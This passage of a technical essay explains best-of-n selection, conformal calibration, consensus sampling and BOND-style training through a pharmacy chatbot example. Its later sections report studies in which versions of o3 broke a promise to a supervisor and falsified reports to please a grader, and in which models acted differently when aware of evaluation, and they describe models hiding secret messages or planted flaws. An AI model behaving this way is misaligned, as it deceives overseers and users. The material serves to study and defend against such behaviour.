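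The bracketed term is the chance that at least one reply passes, and it rises towards 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction $a/s$ is the share of good replies among those that pass, and it doesn't depend on $N$. For any one message, retrying therefore makes the system answer more often but doesn't make its answers any better.

Across many messages, the answers get worse. Retries go mostly to the difficult messages, where the filter was withholding almost everything. Take 1,000 customers, 100 of whom send difficult messages:

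| Tries allowed | Good reply | Bad reply | No reply | Bad replies among those shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 865 | 10 | 125 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 923 | 23 | 54 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 944 | 43 | 13 | 4.4% |
| Unlimited | 951 | 49 | 0 | 4.9% |

Going from one try to three gives 58 more customers a good reply and 13 more a bad one. Going from three to ten adds about 20 of each. If one bad reply cancels the benefit of five good ones, the pharmacy should retry only once. The second try is worth it because it adds about 49 good replies and 7 bad ones, but the third adds only about 8 good and 6 bad.

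Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming, where the filter is a set of tests. They counted a program as wrong if it passed the usual tests but failed a more thorough set. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of tries was often below ten, even with free computation, and for weak models it could be zero. Weaker models also produced more of these wrong programs, so some could not match a single attempt by a stronger model no matter how many times they tried.

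Additional checkers, like additional reward models in an ensemble, tend to miss the same errors. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. A majority vote can even increase the share of accepted drafts that are wrong. Suppose each judge passes a correct draft 90% of the time and a draft with one very plausible error 80% of the time. A majority of three judges then passes the correct draft 97.2% of the time and the wrong one 89.6% of the time. Compared with a single judge, the vote passes 8% more correct drafts and 12% more wrong ones. Iyengar found this effect with real judges on the mathematics problems but not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

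### Setting the threshold from graded examples

All of these calculations require a developer to estimate error rates. Conformal methods instead use graded examples, called calibration data, to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. They assume nothing about how the language model works.

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, apply the idea to a growing set of drafts:

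1. Draw a draft from the model.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to a draft already in the set. Otherwise add it.
3. Stop if the set as a whole looks good enough, or if the sampling budget has run out. If not, draw again.

Each of the three judgements (quality, similarity and when to stop) has a threshold, and calibration tests combinations of these thresholds. Suppose the pharmacy wants 95% confidence that the set will lack an acceptable reply for at most 10% of messages. A pharmacist grades the drafts for 100 past messages and finds that, with one combination, four of the sets contain nothing acceptable. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of four or fewer failures would be only 2.4%. This is below the 5% limit, so the combination passes. It would not pass with five failures, because the chance of five or fewer is 5.8%. Testing many combinations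 makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so Quach and colleagues correct for the number tested. If no combination passes, the method returns no sets for any message.

In tests on X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, the average failure rate never exceeded the target. But the guarantee is only that the set contains an acceptable reply. That could help a pharmacist who reads five drafts and sends one, but not a chatbot that must send a single reply. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) moves away from such thresholds and calibrates the distribution that the model's outputs are drawn from.

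In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) certify individual replies instead. The model writes one reply to each message in a batch, a second model predicts how good each reply is, and the method releases some and withholds the rest. On average, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the released replies are bad, where the developer chooses $\alpha$.

To decide, the method compares each new reply with the bad replies in the calibration data. With $n$ graded replies, it computes

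$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of bad graded replies that score at least as high}}{n+1}$$

Suppose the pharmacist has graded 19 replies and found five bad ones, with predicted scores of 0.35, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55 and 0.71. Four new replies arrive:

| Predicted score | Bad graded replies at or above it | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| 0.88 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
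| 0.40 | 4 | 5/20 = 0.25 |

A standard rule, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sets the cutoff. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest $p$ is no more than $\alpha k/4$, where 4 is the size of the batch, and releases the $k$ replies with the smallest $p$. With $\alpha = 0.10$, the second smallest value just meets its limit of 0.05, and the third exceeds its limit of 0.075, so the pharmacy sends two replies and passes the other two to a pharmacist. With $\alpha = 0.15$, it would send three.

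Gui, Jin and Ren tested the method on trivia questions with two older models. At a target of 5%, it released about half of the acceptable answers from Llama 2 and almost none from the weaker OPT. A few hundred graded examples were enough. Asking the model how confident it was and releasing the answers above a cutoff missed the target and released fewer acceptable answers.

The guarantee weakens when replies go out one at a time, as they do in a chat. For a batch of one, it ensures only that at most a share $\alpha$ of *all messages* lead to a bad released reply. If $\alpha$ is 5% and the chatbot answers only one message in five, the guarantee allows up to a quarter of its answers to be bad. A hospital can collect a day's X-ray reports and certify them together, but a customer asking about a missed tablet needs a reply before a batch would fill.

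The guarantee also applies only to the graders' definition of "good". The trivia test accepted any answer that shared enough wording with a reference answer. An X-ray report counted as good if it matched the radiologist's on at least 12 of 14 findings, so a certified report could still differ on two. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) makes the same point about programs that turn questions into database queries, where the labels that mark a query as correct determine the reported risk.

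### Which messages the guarantee covers

Conformal guarantees hold only on average, over cases that resemble the calibration data. The new messages and the graded ones must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Even if 5% of replies are bad on average, the share can be much higher on some topics. And a user who wants to provoke a bad reply has no reason to write messages like the ones the pharmacist graded. If 1% of customers switch to messages on which the filter always fails, they all get bad replies, but the average barely changes.

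Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested whether thresholds set on one dataset still worked on another where the model's error rate was above the target. The models extracted names from text, answered questions and sorted items into categories. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers, and adjusting them along the way also failed. A monitor did better, in that it certified none of the 16, but it needed the true result for every case, which a chatbot's developer rarely has.

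Even without a change in the cases, a good guarantee can require a lot of refusals. If a model's error rate is $\mu$ and the target is a lower rate $\alpha$, any such method must withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of its answers. Imagine 100 answers, 24 of them wrong, and a target of 10%. A perfect filter would withhold only wrong answers, and would have to withhold 15.6 of them on average, leaving 8.4 wrong out of 84.4. Real filters withhold good answers too. On one set of factual questions, where the models in Kotte's test averaged an 80% error rate, the minimum was 78%. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method, the best of three statistical tests could certify only 80 at strict targets. A developer can work out the minimum before building anything, and a high figure means that the generator needs improving first.

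### Answering only when models agree

A filter can use agreement among models to decide which answers to accept, without a trained reward model. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families correctly answered 95.6% of the problems in one mathematics set when it had to answer them all. When it answered only if all four agreed, it covered 85% of the problems and got 99.5% of those right. Unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro, two harder sets with questions from many subjects, because the models made the same mistakes.

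Medicine has the same difficulty. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) proposes examining how a panel reached agreement over several rounds, as well as whether it agreed. When shown evidence against their answer, panels abandoned a wrong consensus 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and a correct one 3.3% to 5.5% of the time. A change of answer is therefore a useful warning, but panels still kept roughly three-quarters or more of their wrong answers. For this reason, the paper's method, ProbeGuard, combines such signals with a conformal threshold, which it certifies separately for different groups of cases.

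### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use agreement differently. They address harm that nobody can see in the finished output, such as a secret message hidden in the choice of words or a security hole planted in a long program. A model that hides a message has to write particular sentences, so it gives them a much higher probability than an ordinary model would. Comparing the models' probabilities can reveal that a message is hidden even if nobody could tell from reading the text.

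The developer chooses three numbers: how many models to use ($k$), how many of them to count on being safe ($s$), and how many rounds to allow ($R$). The developer need not know which models are the safe ones. The procedure is short:

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and have it write a reply.
2. Compute the probability that each of the $k$ models would have given that exact reply.
3. Divide the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities by the average of all $k$. Release the reply with a probability equal to the result.
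4. If the reply was not released, start again. After $R$ unsuccessful rounds, abstain.

Suppose the pharmacy uses two models and counts on one being safe, so $k = 2$ and $s = 1$. Someone has tampered with model B, and only three replies are possible:

| Reply | Model A | Model B | Lower | Average | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't take two." | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.4500 | 67% |
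| "Ask your pharmacist." | 0.399 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.2995 | 67% |
| "Take both." | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.2505 | 0.4% |

If the system showed the reply of a randomly chosen model, a quarter of customers would get advice to take both tablets. With one round of consensus sampling, 0.1% get that advice, but half of all customers get no answer. With three rounds, 0.17% get the bad advice and 12% get no answer.

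The guarantee follows from the arithmetic of a single round. Step 1 produces a given reply with its average probability across all the models, and step 3 multiplies this by a fraction whose denominator is that same average. The averages cancel, so the round releases the reply with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models give it. This is at most the average probability that the $s$ safest models give it. The chance of a bad reply is therefore at most the average risk of those models in one round, and at most $R$ times that over $R$ rounds, or 0.3% for the three rounds in the example. Unlike conformal guarantees, this limit holds for every message and every definition of "bad", including one that nobody has thought of.

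Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images. For each of 30 prompts, three sources produced pictures that looked equally innocent, but one source hid a fictitious credit card number in its picture. Choosing a source at random would have returned a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. However, thirty prompts are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 12%, and the tampered source was easy to catch because it put all its probability on its own image.

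### How much the models must overlap

The limit on risk does not cover how often the system answers, which depends on how much the safe models overlap. Their overlap is the sum, over all possible replies, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each reply. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, the probability that the system abstains after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$. This bound is 35% after ten rounds and 12% after 20, but at 20 rounds the limit on risk is 20 times the risk of the safe models. If safe models are not in the majority, a hostile model can force the system to abstain every time.

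Overlap shrinks quickly as replies get longer. Suppose two safe models write the same message and differ only in small choices, such as "do not" or "don't", where each model prefers a different form and uses it 70% of the time. If a reply contains five independent choices like this, the models overlap by 33%. With 50 choices, they overlap by 0.33%, and a two-model system would abstain 72% of the time even after 100 rounds. Real models may overlap more, because a model that has started with one form tends to keep using it. Kalai and colleagues suggest building models to stay close to a shared standard, and point out that short or tightly specified answers overlap more naturally.

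The method also requires access to the probability each model assigns to any given reply, which providers of commercial models do not always allow. The risk limit applies to one message, so the total risk from repeated questions can exceed it. The models must fail separately, so Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against a flaw planted in one model than against prompts that get past the safeguards of many models at once.

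*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) tested consensus sampling on models that shared a useful behavior but each had an unwanted one. In the simplest test, both models ended their replies with a joke, but each began with its own odd prefix. Consensus sampling produced no prefixes because it abstained on all 64 requests. When the unwanted behavior was bad medical advice, consensus sampling returned almost no medical replies. In a third test, where the unwanted behavior was a subtle preference for certain animals, it rarely abstained but let through more of that preference than the paper's own method did.

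That method checks for agreement at every token. In one version, it takes the lowest probability that any model gives each possible next token and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It can then drop a disputed word and continue the reply. In the joke test, 305 of 320 replies kept the joke and none had a prefix. Kalai and colleagues' limit does not apply to this method, because the rescaling can raise the probability of a reply a little at every token. Agreement also protects users only while the bad models are outnumbered. With a rule that required support from three of four models, 1 of 80 medical replies was bad when one model was badly trained, 13 when two were, and 36 when three were.

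### What no outside filter can promise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no general filter can make every generator safe, if certain widely used cryptographic assumptions hold. One theorem shows that, for some language models, no filter that checks the user's message and runs much faster than the model can tell some harmful messages from innocent ones. Another covers filters that check the reply. For any model, there is a second model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can separate the second model's harmful replies from the first model's safe ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model.

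These results rule out a guarantee that one outside filter will work for every possible model. They don't show that filters fail on the models people use, or how often. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but add that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until somebody exploited them. They also say a filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Advice to take a double dose is usually easy to recognise as harmful, and a filter that catches 90% of it is useful. The theorems matter more for replies whose harm is hard to judge, such as a long program or a business plan with a discriminatory effect, and for a generator that someone may have built to deceive.

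Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model and that intelligence and judgement belong together. The first claim is right if "safety" means a guarantee for every model. The second goes further than the proofs. They show that outside access is not enough in some cases, but they don't show that building judgement into the model would succeed. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) re-examines the theorem on reply filters in a framework that specifies when an attacker can see the model or alter its training data. Those details matter to the pharmacy because a customer who can only type messages has far less power than someone who built the generator.

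The theorem on reply filters does not apply to consensus sampling, which compares probabilities without evaluating the text. However, consensus sampling needs safe models whose output distributions overlap. The theorem also does not apply to a closed list of replies, because staff can read every reply in advance, though the selector can still choose the wrong one.

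## Training the selector's choices into the model

Ball and colleagues concluded that judgement belongs inside the model. A developer who already has a selector can try to build its judgement into the generator by training the generator on the replies the selector picks. If this works, the generator writes such replies on its first attempt, and the system no longer needs 16 drafts for every customer.

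### Fine-tuning on selected replies

Thoppilan and colleagues used LaMDA's quality and safety scorers to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the model's original training data, keeping 800,000. They then fine-tuned the generator to write those replies. Because the replies weren't LaMDA's own drafts, they could include good ones that it would seldom have written.

The same scorers also filtered and ranked LaMDA's live replies. Using them twice gives little extra protection against their mistakes. If they miss some kind of bad advice, examples of it stay in the training data, the generator learns from them, and the live filter passes the resulting replies.

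Developers can also select training replies from the model's own drafts, a method Lambert calls rejection sampling. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives Meta's Llama 2 as an example. In each round, the current model wrote several replies to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the chosen replies. Meta used only this method for the first four versions of the chat model, then added reinforcement learning. After one round, the model was worse at writing rhymes, so Meta began mixing in the best replies from earlier rounds.

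### BOND's target

Fine-tuning on the winners teaches the generator nothing about the drafts that lost. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, a method from Google DeepMind, instead work out how often best-of-n would give each reply and train the model to match those probabilities. They write the probability of reply $y$ as

$$P_n(y) = Q(y) \times F(y)^{n-1} \times \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{F^-(y)}{F(y)}\right)^{i-1}$$

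This is Beirami and colleagues' formula, rearranged to show how selection changes the base model's probability $Q(y)$. As before, $F(y)$ is the chance that a single draft scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The middle factor lowers the probability of low-ranking replies. The last factor accounts for drawing the same reply more than once, and for long replies it is usually close to $n$. With eight drafts, a reply in the middle of the ranking becomes $8 \times 0.5^7$, or one-sixteenth, as likely as before. A reply at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.8 times as likely, and the best reply becomes eight times as likely.

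Sessa and colleagues, like Gui, Garbacea and Veitch, show that best-of-n matches the ideal result of KL-penalised training in which the reward is roughly the logarithm of the reply's percentile. That reward rises steeply at the bottom of the ranking. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 50th adds 3.9, while moving from the 50th to the top adds only 0.7. BOND therefore gives more reward for avoiding bad replies than for finding excellent ones.

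Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the reward harder to exploit than the raw score. It should help when a reward model gives one reply a far too high score, because the reply can't rank higher than first. But it doesn't correct a wrong ranking. In the earlier pharmacy example, the instructions to take both tablets had the highest score, so BOND would treat them as the best possible reply.

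### Matching the target in both directions

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on which one comes first. Suppose best-of-n almost always gives the pharmacy's customer one of two good replies, equally often. Two trained models each differ from it in one way:

| | "Don't take two." | "Ask your pharmacist." | "Take both." | Forward KL (nats) | Backward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
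| Best-of-n | 49.995% | 49.995% | 0.01% | – | – |
| Model A | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Model B | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 1.34 |

The forward divergence averages over the replies that best-of-n gives, so it mainly penalises a model for rarely giving one of them. By this measure Model B is closer to the target, even though it gives dangerous advice to one customer in five. The backward divergence averages over the trained model's replies, so it penalises Model B heavily for that advice.

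Fine-tuning on best-of-n's winners, as Meta did, reduces the forward divergence. Reducing the backward divergence requires a form of reinforcement learning. BOND combines the two in a weighted average called the Jeffreys divergence. Sessa and colleagues tested it by training a model to summarise news articles, estimating each summary's percentile from 16 drafts. With equal weights, training reduced both divergences and raised the percentiles about as much as training on the backward divergence alone, and more than training on the forward divergence alone.

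### Repeating best-of-two

When $n$ is large, sampling the target takes a lot of compute, and the target is sensitive to errors in the estimated percentiles. Sessa and colleagues avoid these problems by repeating a selection with a small $n$. Choosing the best of two replies, each of which is already the best of two, is the same as choosing the best of four. If training copied the result exactly each time, $M$ rounds of best-of-two would produce best-of-$2^M$, so ten rounds would match best-of-1,024.

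Their practical version, J-BOND, draws three replies to each prompt: one from the model in training and two from an "anchor", a slightly older version of it. It then changes the weights in two ways:

1. It makes the better of the anchor's two replies more likely.
2. If the model's own reply scored below both of the anchor's, it makes that reply less likely. The penalty is $\ln 16$, or about 2.77.

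With this penalty, the crude test agrees with the logarithmic reward for a median reply. Such a reply loses to both anchor replies a quarter of the time, so its average reward is $-\tfrac{1}{4}\ln 16 = \ln 0.5$. After each step, the anchor moves a little towards the current model. On Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, moving the anchor 2% of the way at every step gave the same reward as replacing it every 50 steps, with much less divergence from the starting model.

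A developer using the iterated method doesn't have to choose $n$ in advance but still has to decide when to stop. In the pharmacy example with the overrated reply, average quality would be near its peak after five perfect rounds, which match best-of-32. After ten, 64% of customers would get the dangerous instructions, even though the average score from the reward model would have risen with every round.

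Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with ordinary reinforcement learning on Gemma 7B, running the latter at four KL penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND reached a higher reward for a given divergence than reinforcement learning did at any of the four. Both methods were trained on the same reward model that scored them, so the comparison can't show which produced better replies. Google used J-BOND for several released models, including Gemma 1.1. The 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma 1.1 beat the similarly sized Mistral 7B on safety and on following instructions, but a comparison of two whole models is weak evidence about the training algorithm.

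Two other methods from 2024 have almost the same aim. BoNBoN, from Gui, Garbacea and Veitch, fine-tunes the model on the best draft in each batch and trains it to prefer that draft to the worst one. Variational best-of-n, from Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, uses BOND's target but only the backward divergence, and has no moving anchor. Sessa and colleagues consider the anchor critical to BOND's results.

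### What the developer gives up

A model trained this way writes one reply per message and can show it word by word. But the developer loses the guarantee that a reply making up a share $\varepsilon$ of the base model's drafts is returned with probability at most $n\varepsilon$, because that guarantee applies only to systems that return one of the $n$ drafts.

A trained model can match the selector closely and still exceed the selector's limit. In the earlier example, best-of-16 gives fatal advice at most 0.16% of the time. A trained model whose backward divergence from best-of-16 is only 0.01 nats could give that advice 1% of the time, and at 0.1 nats, 4.3% of the time. The training doesn't aim for these outcomes, but a small average divergence doesn't rule them out, so the developer has to test the trained model itself after each round.

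The developer also loses the log of rejected drafts that an investigator could consult after a bad reply. Rejected drafts from training may still be saved, but they were written for training prompts rather than the prompt that led to the bad reply.

Changing the selector's goal now takes another training run, as with other forms of direct optimisation. In the meantime, the pharmacy could add a reranker on top of the trained model, but the limits on how much each step can raise a reply's probability multiply. If the model perfectly copies best-of-16, choosing from four of its drafts can make a reply up to 64 times as likely as it was in the original base model.

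### Training a model whose drafts a selector will choose from

Training for the best single reply may produce a poor generator for a reranker. Imagine two generators for the pharmacy. The steady one always writes replies of quality 0.7. The varied one writes an excellent reply, worth 1, half the time and a poor one, worth 0.3, the other half. With a perfect selector, their average quality is:

| Generator | One draft | Best of four | Worst of four |
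|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Varied | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.34 |

Ordinary training would favor the steady generator, but a developer who plans to draw four drafts should want the varied one. The last column matters if users repeat a request until they get the worst reply available.

InfAlign, from Balashankar and colleagues at Google (2025), adapts training to the selection procedure that will follow it. They prove that ordinary KL-penalised training, with a suitably altered reward, produces the best generator for a given procedure. Their method replaces each reply's score with its percentile among the base model's replies, transforms the percentiles, and trains the model on the result. If best-of-n will follow, the transformation exaggerates differences near the top of the ranking, where the winning reply will come from. To resist users who keep retrying, it exaggerates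 differences near the bottom. They report improvements of up to 3% to 8% in win rates measured after selection.

This makes the generator depend more on its selector. If the pharmacy removed the reranker to save money, half the pharmacy's customers would get a poor reply from the varied generator.

### Does selection leave the generator's dispositions alone?

Best-of-n doesn't change the generator's weights, so it can't give it new habits. Some people may therefore consider it safer than training, which can change how a model behaves in situations that no selector has scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of such a change. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning for capabilities, without safety training.

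They wanted to know whether the model did what its developers intended or what it expected the grader (the automated process that scores its work in training) to reward. The two usually coincide, so they created a conflict. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. This is how often each copy broke it:

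| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed wishes made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. A test that tempted the models to falsify reports gave a similar result. In a separate experiment on harmless choices of coding style, later versions also sided with the grader more often on average across 14 sets of tasks, though the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later versions being better at absorbing the documents, and found none that accounted for the change.

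Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how training can strengthen a habit that nobody meant to reward. For a trait that is visible in the reply itself, the change in its average level after a training step is

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where $s$ measures how strongly a reply shows the trait and $\omega$ is the factor by which training changed the reply's probability. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes a population. A trait becomes more common if the replies that show it tend to gain probability, even if the trait did nothing to earn them their reward.

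Soubki and colleagues ran a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible replies to each, rewarding only quality. A trait positively correlated with quality became more common, and a negatively correlated one became rarer. They also trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions that included another person's suggested answer, rewarding only correct answers. The formula closely tracked how much wrong suggestions came to sway the model.

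The formula doesn't involve the model's weights, so it applies to best-of-n too. Suppose 20% of the pharmacy's drafts flatter the customer, and the selector makes those drafts 1.5 times as likely and the others 0.875 times as likely. Flattery rises to 30% of the replies customers see, as it would after a training step with the same effect. But training can repeat the step. If five steps each favoured flattery as strongly, flattery would reach 79%. With the reranker, it would stay at 30%, and would return to 20% if the reranker were removed.

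Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, presents a more detailed framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as finding out what the grader rewards, over tricks that work in only one kind of task. This is because the general strategies are reinforced in every task. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. In it, even a very unlikely tendency to reason about reward can come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

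There is a good case that training changes dispositions in ways that selection can't, but that doesn't mean selection is safe. The late version of o3 broke its promise only 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. If a selector drew 16 independent attempts from that model and always preferred a finished task, it would find a promise-breaking attempt 78% of the time. Users would see almost as much dishonesty as from the copy that broke its promise 87% of the time, even though the model hadn't changed.

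Soubki and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a standard stage in training language models, and Højmark and colleagues note that the leading laboratories keep expanding it, so the "base model" in a best-of-n system today has usually had such training already. Adding a reranker doesn't undo the effects of that training, and the $\varepsilon$ in the safety limit has to come from tests of the trained model. Those tests may be misleading, because a model that behaves well to score well with a grader may also behave well whenever it suspects a test. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

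A reward-seeking generator might write its drafts to score highly with the selector. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a released model as a kind of grader, and a reranker's reward model has a similar role. However, they did not test a generator with a reranker.

Training can improve dispositions as well. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) summarises an OpenAI study in which reinforcement learning for traits such as truthfulness also improved results on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, which also became more resistant to prompts asking it to play a harmful character. The effect was much weaker in other models, perhaps because their training data was not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve. A reranker can't give a generator this resistance, because anyone who obtains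 the weights can run the model without the reranker. Xu and colleagues made the same point about filters.

### Where AI developers select candidates

Much of the selection now happens during training. To train its 2025 model R1, DeepSeek drew several solutions to each problem from a partly trained model and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 reasoning examples in all. Some reinforcement learning also compares candidates directly. In GRPO, the model writes a group of replies to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Soubki and colleagues used groups of eight replies, and Samyani and Jozdien used groups of 16.

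Developers also select among finished attempts at hard problems. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it reported some coding results from a system that made several parallel attempts at each task, discarded those that broke existing tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. This method, which applies LaMDA's filtering and ranking to software, raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, from 72.7% to 80.2%. The higher score required extra computation, and ordinary users did not necessarily receive answers chosen this way. Three months earlier, Anthropic had said that its previous model's parallel sampling was for research and not available in the released product.

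In 2025, Google offered paying users a parallel mode for Gemini called Deep Think, which explores many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before it answers. An answer that combines several drafts isn't one of the candidates, so the $n\varepsilon$ limit doesn't cover it. If one draft correctly says that a missed tablet can wait until morning and another correctly gives the dose for a different medicine, a careless combination could contain advice that neither draft gave.
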